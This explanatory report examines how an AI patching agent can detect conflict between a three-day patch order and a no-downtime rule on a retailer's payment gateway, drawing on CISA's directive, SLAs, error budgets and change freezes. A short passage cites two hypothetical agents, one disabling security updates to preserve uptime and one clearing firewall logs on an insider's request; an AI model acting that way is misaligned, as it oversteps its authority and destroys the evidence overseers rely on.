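# Patch now or stay online: how an AI agent can detect conflicting instructions before it changes a production system

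## Security patches, production systems and the agents that apply them

Organisations install patches to fix security flaws in their software, and some now give that work to AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that carry out tasks by calling other software. An agent with this job can receive an order to patch a machine at once and, from another part of the organisation, an order not to interrupt the service the machine provides. Sometimes one plan can satisfy both orders, but often the agent lacks the facts to tell whether such a plan exists. Whether it can find out before it changes anything depends first on what a patch does to a running machine.

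### Vulnerabilities and patches

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The glossary entry *vulnerability*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists more than a dozen definitions, many of which cover weak procedures and controls as well as faulty code. A patch deals with the faulty code by changing the software to remove a known flaw. NIST's entry *patch* calls it a "repair job" and adds that developers often find a better solution in time for the next release.

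Patching quickly matters because attackers are more likely to write code that exploits a flaw once the flaw is public. As an interim measure, staff can lower the risk by blocking traffic to the vulnerable software or switching off the feature that contains the flaw, but the flaw remains in the code. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* that only a patch, an update or an upgrade can eliminate a vulnerability completely without removing some function.

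To apply a patch, a person or tool obtains it, checks that nobody has tampered with it, perhaps tests it, copies it to the machines that need it, installs it, activates it and confirms that it is active. Most of the danger to a running service comes from activating the patch, because that can require a restart.

When a program starts, the operating system loads its code from disk into memory and runs it from there, so a process that is already running keeps using the old code after a patch changes the file. Iyigun (2021) explains in *Hotpatching on Windows* that a Windows update almost always needs a reboot because some process is usually using the file that has to change, and Windows cannot unload its core components while their code is executing. Updates also arrive in bundles. Traditionally, if one fix needed a reboot, the whole bundle did, so administrators often put off installing patches.

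Hotpatching avoids the reboot by loading a corrected version of a function into memory and redirecting every new call to it. Microsoft's *Hotpatch for virtual machines* lists the limits of this method on Windows Server 2022. A new baseline update arrives every three months and needs a reboot. Hotpatching excludes drivers, firmware and several other kinds of update. If a hotpatch causes trouble, the administrator has to uninstall it and reboot. When Microsoft cannot deliver an important fix as a hotpatch, it issues an extra baseline, which also needs a reboot. An urgent fix may therefore require a restart when one is least welcome.

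A restart takes a predictable amount of time, but a patch can also change how software behaves, and that change lasts until somebody notices it. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that installing a patch can alter existing security settings, creating a new vulnerability while fixing the old one. They also warn that it can disrupt operations so badly that staff must restore the machine from backups.

Some patches change a system's behaviour deliberately. *Phase 2 of Kerberos RC4 hardening begins* (Wright, 2026) describes a Windows update of April 2026 that closes a flaw in Kerberos, a system for logging in across a network. After the update, the servers that check logins default to a newer form of encryption for any account without its own setting. A device that can handle only the older form may then fail to log in. Administrators can check the logs for warnings beforehand, but the servers record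 a warning only when they cannot issue the new kind of login ticket. In *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4*, Microsoft therefore cautions that an absence of warnings does not guarantee that every non-Windows device will keep working, and tells customers to test. An agent would be wrong to treat a log without warnings as proof that the update is safe.

Interim measures carry a similar risk. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare (2025), a company that filters and carries traffic for many websites, were protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. They began gradually enlarging a memory buffer so that the company's firewall could inspect bigger requests. An internal testing tool could not handle the new size, so they switched it off through a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that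 had gone unnoticed in the code for years. For about 25 minutes, it affected websites that account for some 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The damage came from switching off the tool, a small change that nobody had thought needed a gradual rollout, rather than from a patch or the larger buffer.

### Why one organisation gives both orders

A production system is one that real customers or staff are using now; VITA's *Production*, a glossary entry from the state of Virginia's IT agency, calls it "the live environment". A patch and restart that would do little harm on a test copy can stop people's work on a production system, and the difference between the two may not be visible in the software. The risk can also change by the hour, so approval for the work doesn't establish that it is safe to start now. A participant in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*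 (2022), a study of the healthcare sector, described patching systems that an ambulance service relies on. Staff there telephone the service before they start, even when they already have approval, in case an operation is under way.

In most organisations, the security team has to explain a breach, and the business side has to explain lost sales or a service that customers could not reach. Souppaya and Scarfone describe a long-standing divide between the two: business owners see patching as scheduled downtime plus a risk of unscheduled downtime, and security staff see each delay as more time for attackers. Testing does not settle the disagreement, because although a tested patch is less likely to disrupt the service, testing leaves the flaw open for longer and can still miss problems. The service may also have to be interrupted again. According to *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025), some patches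 fix only part of a group of related vulnerabilities, so staff have to repeat the preparation, testing and installation.

Souppaya and Scarfone think the business side often weighs the harm from outages badly. Managers tend to see an outage caused by a patch as self-inflicted and one caused by an attack as somebody else's doing. Yet an organisation can largely control when a patch causes an outage and has little control over when an attack does. This is a good argument for regular patching, planned months ahead. The argument helps less on a day when the flaw is serious and the system is busy, because the organisation has by then lost most of its control over the timing.

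They recommend settling such conflicts in advance. Both sides agree on a plan, and the inventory lists for each machine how soon a law or policy requires a fix and when the machine may restart, for example only during a monthly maintenance outage. If nobody has done this, or the record is out of date, the two instructions arrive separately, and whoever installs the patch has to deal with any contradiction between them. A human administrator can call a colleague, while an agent has to rely on its instructions, the records it can read and the tools its operators have connected.

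### How a patching agent works

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as a language model connected to tools, outside data, memory and a way to plan. To apply a patch, an agent generally starts by reading its instructions and any relevant records, including the security team's order, the calendar of business rules and the inventory of machines. It then calls read-only tools, which look things up without changing them. One might report which version of a program a server is running, and another which systems have connected to it this week. Finally, it calls tools that change the system by installing the patch, restarting the software or sending traffic elsewhere. The agent has to detect any conflict between orders before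 this last stage, because a restart interrupts the service as soon as it begins.

Software can roughly separate actions that read a system from actions that change it. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only, as potentially destructive or as safe to call twice. A tool without labels is treated as one that makes changes and may be destructive. The program that runs the agent can then let read-only calls through and ask a person to confirm the rest. The protocol defines these labels only as hints. A dishonest provider can mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it, many providers attach no labels, and programs vary in how strictly they apply the cautious default. The labels also describe the tool and not the system it acts on, so "restart" would carry the same label on a test copy as on a payment system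 in the middle of a sale.

Current products involve people at different points in this sequence. A Microsoft agent ranks the vulnerabilities on a company's devices and gives administrators step-by-step guidance on fixing them. At Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, agents prepare changes to the company's own code and engineers decide whether to accept them. One team there reported resolving more than 120 vulnerabilities in three months. Tenable, a security vendor, demonstrates an agent that takes one typed sentence, looks up the critical vulnerabilities on a named server and triggers the patching. The sentence in the demonstration specifies the server and the two products to use, but not who depends on the server or when it may restart.

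Writing a patch is a separate skill from installing one. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two models of mid-2026 to write patches for six serious vulnerabilities. The models had a low success rate, and some of their patches subtly changed how the application behaved. An agent that applies a vendor's finished patch doesn't run the risk of writing a flawed one, but it has to know whether, when and on whose authority to apply the patch.

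The six agencies give two hypothetical examples of an agent mishandling security patches. In one, an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. In the other, an agent has wide permissions so that it can install patches, and when an insider asks it to patch every device and clear the firewall logs, it does both. The first agent ignores the need for security, and the second treats anything its permissions allow as approved by someone with authority. The agencies conclude that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Patching a live payment service is plainly high-risk and sensitive, yet products that could attempt it are already on sale.

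### The payment gateway

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's security team tells an agent at 09:00 on a Friday, as a busy sales weekend begins, to patch a serious flaw in the company's payment gateway within three calendar days. The gateway is the internet-facing service that passes customers' card payments to the banks. A business rule of "no downtime on payment services" applies from Friday 00:00 to Tuesday 00:00, so it covers all the time the agent has to apply the patch.

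With its read-only tools the agent finds four more things:

- The gateway runs on two nodes, that is, two machines with the same software, and the patch needs a six-minute restart of each.
- Staff last tested switching traffic from one node to the other 14 months ago.
- The inventory names as the gateway's owner a team that the company dissolved in March.
- Traffic records contain two callers, systems that send requests to the gateway, that do not appear in the dependency register, the company's list of what relies on what.

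The agent could patch and restart the nodes one at a time, sending all traffic to the other node each time. If the switch works, customers may notice nothing. But a test from 14 months ago is weak evidence that it will work today, because the software or its settings may have changed since, and this weekend a single node would have to carry a load that two normally share. The unlisted callers could be a pair of forgotten monitoring scripts or the system that releases orders to the warehouse, which might fail during the switch. The only entry that should tell the agent whom to ask points to a team that no longer exists.

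The agent's two instructions are clearly worded, but there is a good deal it does not know. The security team may want the patch itself by the deadline, or it may be enough to block the route of attack over the weekend. "No downtime" may forbid restarting one node while the other takes payments, or it may forbid only a failure that customers would notice. The agent also does not know whether any plan satisfies both orders, whether it could find that out without touching the gateway, or who may now accept the risk of failed payments or of a weekend with the flaw still open. Nor does it know what the two callers are or what happens to them when a node goes down. Would today's agents stop to ask any of this before the first restart? If the answers do not come in time, may an agent act on the most likely ones?

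## What an order to patch at once requires

A security directive is an order to deal with a flaw by a deadline, whether it comes from a regulator or from the organisation itself. The security team's directive to the agent contains little more than a task and a deadline, so the agent has to work out which actions would satisfy it and when the time allowed began. Regulators usually give more detail. On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect the government's civilian networks, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. It gives agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws.

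Federal civilian agencies have to obey such a directive. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) excludes national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It covers systems that another organisation runs on an agency's behalf, but according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, it binds the contractor directly only where the contract requires it. CISA encourages private companies to adopt the same approach but cannot require them to. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), warns that readers may mistake the deadlines for a schedule that every organisation should follow. An agent could make the same mistake. If a retailer's security team adopts the three-day deadline, that deadline rests on the team's authority within the company, and someone there can extend it.

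The directive replaces two earlier ones. The first, from 2019, dealt with systems reachable from the internet. The second, from 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that the 2021 rules gave agencies 14 days to fix a newer flaw on the list and six months to fix an older one, however exposed the machine was. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines.

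### How the deadline depends on the flaw and the machine

The length of the deadline depends on four questions:

- **Public exposure.** Can people whom the organisation has not authenticated, or does not trust, reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Known exploitation.** Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- **Automation.** Can attackers reliably automate the whole sequence of finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw?
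- **Technical impact.** Does the attacker gain total control of the vulnerable software, or only partial control? Reading all the information on the system also counts as total.

Of the four, only exposure depends on the machine rather than the flaw, so the same flaw can have different deadlines on two servers. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, publishes the full set of combinations in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. SSVC stands for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method for choosing an action by answering a few questions. With the more familiar severity scores, which run from 0 to 10, readers have to decide what action a score requires.

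| In KEV catalogue | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if control is partial | Deadline if control is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
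| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

Forensic triage is a quick check of the machine for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

Any flaw with at least three of the four risk factors must be patched within three days. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, also gave reporters this rule, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. With fewer than three factors, the deadline also depends on which ones are present. Being listed in the KEV catalogue is enough to shorten it to 14 days. A flaw that gives an attacker total control has no fixed deadline if it is not in the catalogue, the attack cannot be automated and the machine is not exposed.

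None of the four questions covers what the machine is for, how many people rely on it or how much harm an interruption would do. A payment gateway and a forgotten test server have the same deadline if both are on the internet with the same flaw. An agent can therefore apply the table correctly and still not know whether it may restart the machine.

An agent may also struggle to fill in the answers. CISA states that it publishes the three answers about the flaw for every vulnerability with an identifier in the public CVE list, so each agency only has to determine whether its own machine is exposed. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the real coverage at 45.8% of those vulnerabilities. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data to fill the gap, so he has an interest in the figure, but an agent should be ready to find the fields for automation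 and impact empty. For automation, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, describes a rule that a cloud provider must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they cannot. With a rule like this, an agent doesn't have to guess what an empty field means, because somebody with authority has already decided.

A flaw's absence from the KEV catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Wiley Rein points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them, and Garrity writes that evidence of exploitation often exists days, months or even years before the listing. The deadline can also change while an agent is working. For example, a flaw on an exposed machine that gives an attacker total control but is hard to exploit automatically has a deadline of 14 days. Once CISA adds it to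 the catalogue, the deadline becomes three days, with forensic triage. An agent that classified the flaw one day would therefore have to check the catalogue again the next.

Exposure can be hard to establish because an organisation has to know which machines it has. CISA (2026) therefore requires agencies to identify and tag all the publicly exposed assets they manage, and to confirm their internet addresses and domain names every quarter.

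### The case for three days

CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that Butera and his colleague Jonathan Spring cited Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches to justify the directive. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, about 14 times as long as a three-day deadline.

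These figures show that defenders are very slow to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. They do not measure how soon attacks begin after a patch appears, which matters more in choosing a deadline. CISA writes cautiously that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time available. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports a blunter statement from Butera, who said that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously and in large numbers. That is a good reason to patch automatable flaws within days, but it does not explain why the deadline should be three days rather than two or five. The choice seems to depend partly on what agencies can manage, since Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it expected agencies to be able to meet that deadline.

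It is uncertain whether agencies can meet the three-day deadline. CISA tried the scheme on the records of one large agency and found that 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep to them. Wiley Rein calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic". One agency's records are not enough to show whether the deadlines are workable, and fixing even 1% of the flaws on a large network may be a lot of work for three days.

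CISA has also set very short deadlines in individual cases. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta reported one such order, for PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*. The extent of successful attacks was still unclear. An agent that installs patches should expect some orders to arrive before the people giving them know how bad the problem is.

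### What satisfies the order

People often shorten "deal with this flaw by Monday" to "patch this by Monday", but the two can require different things. Satter reports that agencies with vulnerable software or equipment must fix it, disable it or remove it from the internet within the deadline. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) describes a similarly broad definition of remediation as any action that eliminates the vulnerability, including isolating the machine, mitigating the flaw or uninstalling the software.

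Wiley Rein reads the accompanying guidance more narrowly, as saying that an agency should normally install the available patch and should contact CISA about "special use cases" in which it would have severe difficulty doing so. For flaws that have no patch, Qualys believes the directive allows isolation and other protective measures in the meantime, while Wiley Rein finds that the guidance does not address the case. Qualys sells a product for reducing risk without patches, which is a reason to give its view slightly less weight, but Satter's account supports its main point that an agency has alternatives to patching. The most plausible reading is that agencies should normally patch, and that an agency which cannot do so in time may have other options but has to raise the difficulty with CISA. An agent that runs into such a difficulty should report it to a person, because the difficulty does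 not give it permission to choose an alternative itself.

The patching guide by Souppaya and Scarfone gives a vocabulary for the alternatives. They distinguish four responses to the risk from a vulnerability:

- An organisation can **accept** the risk, for instance because its existing defences are good enough.
- It can **mitigate** the risk by patching or by taking an interim measure.
- It can **transfer** part of the risk, by buying insurance or by moving to a service whose vendor does the patching.
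- It can **avoid** the risk by uninstalling the software or retiring the machine.

Several forms of mitigation and avoidance, with very different effects on customers, might satisfy an order to remove the danger by Monday. Customers may not notice a new firewall rule, but uninstalling the software that takes card payments would end the sale. Accepting the risk or insuring against it would not satisfy the order.

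Souppaya and Scarfone also accept that immediate patching is sometimes not viable. The vendor may not have released a patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. The organisation may need to test first, wait for a scheduled outage window, update other software that works with the patched program, or train its staff. They recommend maintenance plans for four scenarios: routine patching, emergency patching, emergency mitigation and unpatchable assets. An order that says only "patch now" could fall under emergency patching or emergency mitigation. If the company has written such plans, the agent may be able to tell from them which one applies.

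Some interim measures also change the deadline. Inside Privacy notes that taking a system off the internet can lengthen the time allowed. In the table, disconnecting the machine moves the deadline from three days to 60 for an automatable flaw that gives total control and is not in the KEV catalogue, and from three days to 14 for an automatable flaw that is in the catalogue but gives only partial control. If the flaw has all four risk factors, disconnecting the machine removes only one, and the deadline stays at three days. Yet according to Satter, taking the machine off the internet is one way to comply. An agency in that position would need to ask CISA whether disconnecting the machine had met its obligation or whether it still had to patch within three days.

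Under the table alone, a firewall rule that blocks only the vulnerable route does not extend the deadline, because CERT/CC defines exposure as a property of the whole machine, and the machine is still on the internet. FedRAMP instead has cloud providers consider whether attackers can reach the *vulnerability* over the internet. A provider that mitigates a flaw until attackers can no longer reach it that way, or can no longer automate the attack, does not have to fix it fully. FedRAMP says CISA has confirmed that providers who follow these rules meet the directive's expectations. The same firewall rule could therefore be enough for a cloud provider but leave an agency with a three-day deadline for an identical machine. FedRAMP also allows a provider to miss the deadline for a flaw in the KEV catalogue if it has "valid technical reasons", a phrase that a person would have to interpret.

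### Whether a deadline rules out testing

A three-day deadline sets when an agent must finish installing a patch, but it is not an instruction to skip testing. The directive does require agencies to fix each vulnerability as quickly as possible and no later than the deadline, and FedRAMP tells cloud providers to work much faster than the maximum. But even Qualys, which has a strong commercial interest in recommending automation, advises customers under the three-day deadline to automate patching on laptops and workstations and to patch production systems in stages, checking the results as they go.

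Qualys also reports that its customers' systems received more than 40 million autonomous patch deployments over a year, and that fewer than 0.1% needed rolling back. That low rate is a poor reason for an agent to skip the tests. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean tens of thousands of rollbacks, and it counts only the problems that somebody noticed and chose to undo. Qualys offers the figure as evidence that automation is safe for most patching of laptops and workstations, where a bad restart interrupts one person's work. A bad restart on a shared gateway could affect every customer.

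For some flaws, acting at once would even defeat the purpose of the directive. Where the table requires forensic triage, the order of the steps matters, because an attacker may already be inside the machine. The Record quotes CISA's warning that a patch "generally does not evict a threat actor". The accompanying guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, recommends this sequence, counted from the moment CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue:

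1. Within two hours, staff establish whether the flaw calls for triage and, if so, start the response.
2. Within 24 hours, they preserve the evidence that a machine loses when it powers off, such as the contents of its memory, and only then apply the patch.
3. Also within 24 hours, they begin to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the attacker.
4. Between 24 and 48 hours, they examine the evidence for signs of unauthorised access, movement to other machines or stolen data.
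5. By 72 hours, they produce a report with recommended next steps.

An agent that patched and restarted the gateway a minute after receiving its order would wipe the memory that investigators need, making it harder to find out whether anyone had already stolen card details.

The same sequence puts the patch within the first day, which rules out a two-week test cycle, so staff have to decide which checks matter most. Souppaya and Scarfone count testing among the legitimate reasons for not patching immediately, but under a three-day deadline it justifies waiting only hours. That may be enough for the payment gateway, since the two restarts take 12 minutes in all and leave almost three days for other work. The agent's staff could use part of that time to rehearse the switch between the nodes on a test copy and to find out what the two unlisted callers are.

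### The payment gateway in the table

The gateway is on the internet, so it counts as publicly exposed. The security team called the flaw serious but didn't say whether the other three risk factors apply. If at least two do, the table gives three days, and the team's deadline matches a federal agency's. If only one does, the table gives 14 days, and an agency could wait until after the sales weekend. If none does, it gives 60 days. Without touching the gateway, the agent can check whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and may find the answers on automation and control.

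The order sets a three-day deadline and doesn't mention forensic triage. If the team took its deadline straight from the table, only two combinations fit an exposed machine. The flaw is either in the catalogue and gives attackers partial control, or not in the catalogue and gives them total control. In both cases, attackers can automate the attack. But the team may have set the deadline without consulting the table, or may have arranged the triage separately. The agent could get the answer by sending the team a short message instead of relying on this inference.

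If the agent finds that the table would allow 14 days, it still may not replace the team's figure with that one. The directive does not bind a retailer, and the team is free to be stricter than CISA, perhaps because it has seen something in its own logs. The agent can report the difference and ask whether the three days are firm. It should also ask whether an interim measure would be enough until Tuesday.

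The three-day deadline also needs a precise definition. Satter reports three calendar days, while The Record reports 72 hours. Seventy-two hours from 09:00 on Friday end at 09:00 on Monday. Three calendar days end at the end of Sunday if Friday counts as the first day, and at the end of Monday if it does not. If the team counts from the moment CISA listed the flaw, the deadline could be earlier than any of these. The latest of these deadlines is Tuesday 00:00, exactly when the ban on downtime ends. Extending it by one hour would leave time to restart both nodes after the ban.

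## What a no-downtime rule forbids

People use "no downtime" to mean at least five things, and whether the agent can obey both the ban on downtime and the security team's order depends on which meaning applies.

| What "no downtime" may refer to | What it limits | Who can waive it | What a breach usually costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service level agreement (SLA), a contract with customers | Total unavailability, often per month | The customer | A credit against fees; in bad cases, damages or the end of the contract |
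| Service level objective (SLO), an internal target | Total unavailability, or the share of requests that fail | The managers who approved the target | A halt to new releases |
| Maintenance window, an agreed time for work | When staff may interrupt the service | The people who agreed the window | The interruption counts as an ordinary outage |
| Change freeze | Changes to stated systems, whether or not they interrupt anything | A named manager or board | Seldom a set penalty, but whoever made the change has to answer for it |
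| Unwritten habit | Anything that users have come to expect | Nobody in particular | Failures in systems that relied on it |

### Contracts and targets

An SLA and an SLO can set the same numerical target. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's book on keeping large services running, distinguishes them by what happens if the service misses the target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO.

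An agent cannot tell from the uptime percentage alone how much of the allowed downtime a restart would use, because each contract defines downtime differently. IXOPAY's *Service Level Agreement* (2026) promises that its payment platform will be available 99.90% of each month. If IXOPAY announces maintenance at least five business days ahead, customers can make no claim for the first 30 minutes of downtime. IXOPAY may also install urgent security patches at any time, but the 30-minute allowance does not cover that work. InterPayments (2023), another payment company, excludes emergency maintenance from its uptime calculation. The same urgent restart would therefore count against IXOPAY's uptime target but not InterPayments'.

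The penalty for a breach can be tiny. The UK government's *Call-Off Schedule 14 (Service Levels)* (2019), part of a contract for accepting card payments, requires a gateway to be available 99.99% of the time, excluding agreed, scheduled outages. The supplier credits the buyer 0.75% of its charges for each 0.01% of shortfall. A six-minute outage in 30 days lowers availability to about 99.986%, which costs the supplier 0.29% of its charges, or about £55 on the £19,000 bill in the contract's worked example. Larger failures can cost much more, because the buyer is no longer limited to the credit once availability falls below 98%.

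The UK contract describes the £55 credit as a price adjustment, not an estimate of the buyer's loss, so it doesn't show how much a shop would lose in sales. According to Stripe's *Preparing for peak shopping season 2026*, the payment company processed up to 152,000 transactions a minute over the previous year's Black Friday weekend. Six minutes at that rate is more than 900,000 transactions, spread across a great many businesses.

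Only the customer can waive an SLA. The supplier's managers may decide that a breach is worth the credit they would owe the customer, but an agent may not spend the company's money this way unless they have authorized it to.

### The error budget

An organisation normally sets an SLO below 100%. The gap is the error budget, the amount of failure it will tolerate over a period. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the budget in minutes is:

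- for a 99.99% target, 0.01% × 43,200 = 4.32 minutes
- for a 99.9% target, 0.1% × 43,200 = 43.2 minutes

Google's *Availability Table* gives the same figures. If there has been no other downtime, a six-minute outage exceeds the 99.99% budget by more than a third but uses only 14% of the 99.9% budget. If a service with a 99.9% target has already been down for 40 minutes, it has 3.2 minutes left, so an agent has to look up the remaining budget as well as the target.

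Measuring downtime in minutes gives an outage on a quiet night the same weight as an equally long one during a sales weekend. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company instead usually measures the share of requests that succeed, partly because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working. A service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a 99.99% target.

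This method can reverse the result for the six-minute outage. If traffic during the outage is below 72% of the 30-day average, the failed requests fit within even the 99.99% budget. If traffic is more than 7.2 times the average, they exceed even the 99.9% budget. A restart at four in the morning could therefore meet a target that the same restart would miss at the height of the sale.

Using up the error budget does not usually rule out a security patch. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written for a fictional game service, requires a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks to halt all changes except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems. An agent that refused to install an urgent security patch because the budget was used up would be misapplying such a policy. The exception permits the change, but any requests that fail during the restart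 still count against the target.

### Windows, freezes and habits

A maintenance window is a period when staff may interrupt the service. Google's advertising front end used to have regular windows because advertisers worked mostly in business hours, and the company counted those outages as planned downtime. Some windows are only a supplier's default. According to a reply in *Unplanned Maintenance*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the default weekend window for one of Google's database services runs from Friday 22:00 to Monday 06:00, which would cover most of the retailer's sale. Urgent security patches may arrive outside the chosen window, according to another post in the thread.

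Creating a new window takes time. GitLab's *Change Management*, part of the software company's published handbook of internal rules, requires two weeks' notice for high-risk planned work and recommends telling customers five to six weeks ahead if they will lose service. Under rules like these, an agent that receives its order on Friday morning cannot arrange a window before Monday.

A change freeze is often much stricter. Each year GitLab imposes a "hard" freeze that blocks all code releases and infrastructure changes from the Wednesday of Thanksgiving week until early the next Monday. During a serious incident, staff may make a change if both the engineer on call and the incident manager approve. Any other exception needs approval from a vice-president or a delegate. GitLab's *Production Change Lock*, the documentation for one of its deployment tools, lists a senior director as the approver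 instead. A setting in the tool lets a service's owner override the freeze, but according to the documentation this ability "is not considered an exemption", so an agent with access to the setting would still need permission to use it.

The record of a freeze can also be wrong. The title of GitLab's *Hard Production Change Lock* (2025) gives the freeze's end date as 5 January 2026, but the details give it as 5 December 2026. An agent that relied on the details would have held back ordinary changes for eleven extra months.

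An agent that sees "freeze" on a calendar cannot tell from the word alone whether it is an order or a request, because the meaning can vary even within one organisation. According to Stanford University IT's *University IT Freeze Information*, a freeze can require less severe security patches to wait until it ends. For a high-severity patch, the requester has to explain why it cannot wait, whom it affects and what would happen if it went wrong. An associate vice-president and the business office then decide. But the freeze that protects year-end donations has "no formal restrictions", and Stanford only asks staff to move changes that might cause trouble.

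An agent can't look up a habit that nobody wrote down. Google's engineers found that when a service performs much better than its target, users come to rely on the performance they actually get. They began taking Chubby, an internal service, offline on purpose so that other teams would not depend on it too heavily. If the payment gateway has not been offline for two years, the warehouse may have no plan for a six-minute outage, even if the SLO allows one.

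### How to patch without an interruption

The most common method is to patch one node at a time. It needs at least two machines that do the same work and a load balancer, which shares requests between them. For two nodes, the steps are:

1. Stop sending new requests to one node, and let it finish those in progress.
2. Patch the node and restart it.
3. Check that it works, then send it a small share of live traffic.
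4. Restore its full share, and repeat the steps on the other node.

The patched and unpatched versions have to work side by side, often with the same database, and while one node restarts, the other has to handle all the traffic. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends having enough machines to handle peak traffic with the two largest unavailable, so that one can fail unexpectedly while another is down for maintenance. The payment gateway has only two nodes. Even if one can handle the weekend's traffic alone, payments stop if it fails while the other is restarting.

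If this method fails during a sale, the most likely cause is overload. When a node is too busy to answer, the programs calling it often try again, and the extra requests can bring it down completely. A recent load test would show whether one node can handle the traffic, but the gateway's last switching test was 14 months ago. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google handles this risk by requiring an AI agent to send any request to take machines out of service to a separate control system, which checks the spare capacity before it acts. The paper also warns that undoing a faulty release can remove security patches. If the patched gateway node malfunctions and staff restore the old version, they also restore the flaw.

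Another method is to switch to a standby, a second system that holds a copy of the data and normally takes no traffic. Staff patch the standby, test it and confirm that its copy is current, then move all traffic to it and patch the original. They need a reliable way to copy data, and they need to have rehearsed the switch. If the copy is a few seconds behind, the standby may be missing the latest payments. If the original keeps accepting payments after the switch, somebody has to reconcile the two sets of records. Connections can also drop during the switch. GitLab treats a planned switch as high-risk and suggests doing it when traffic is low.

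Live patching updates the kernel, the core of an operating system, without a restart, in the same way as the Windows hotpatching described earlier. Linux moves each running task to the new code once it is no longer using any of the functions being replaced. The administrator needs a kernel that supports the method and a live patch made for that exact version. The change can stall if a task stays inside an old function, and a fix that alters how the kernel arranges its data may be impossible to apply this way. Live patching would not help with the gateway, because the flaw is in the payment software and the patch requires a restart.

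### A ban on interruption or a ban on change

If the retailer's rule forbids only interruptions to service, the agent may patch the nodes one at a time, provided the remaining node can carry the load. A freeze forbids the change itself, so it would rule out the same patch even if every payment went through.

Payment companies have reasons to freeze changes even when they can avoid interruptions. Adyen says its payment processing continues without a break because the service is stateless, meaning a machine can handle each request without remembering earlier ones. It still freezes its code around Black Friday and Cyber Monday because a release could introduce bugs or slow the service down. Switching nodes smoothly would not remove that risk, because the patch itself could be faulty.

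The difference also affects interim measures. Under a ban on interruption, the agent could propose a firewall rule that blocks the route of attack without interrupting payments. A strict freeze like GitLab's would forbid the firewall rule as well as the patch, because both are changes. The agent would then need an exception for either one, so it might do better to request one for the patch, which removes the flaw.

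The retailer's rule mentions downtime, not changes, which suggests that it bans interruptions. But it covers a single busy weekend from midnight to midnight, which looks more like a change freeze. If the writer meant a freeze, even a patch that caused no downtime would break the rule. The agent can search the change calendar for a matching entry, and if it finds none, it has to ask.

### Slow payments, failed payments and emergencies

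Suppose the agent has confirmed that the rule bans only interruption, and that during the switch payments take eight seconds instead of one. By most definitions the service is still available. InterPayments, for instance, counts downtime when a check does not get a successful response, so a slow but successful response would not count. But if the shop's checkout gives up after five seconds, customers see a failed payment. Before treating a slowdown as harmless, the agent should therefore find out how long the checkout waits. A separate speed target may also apply.

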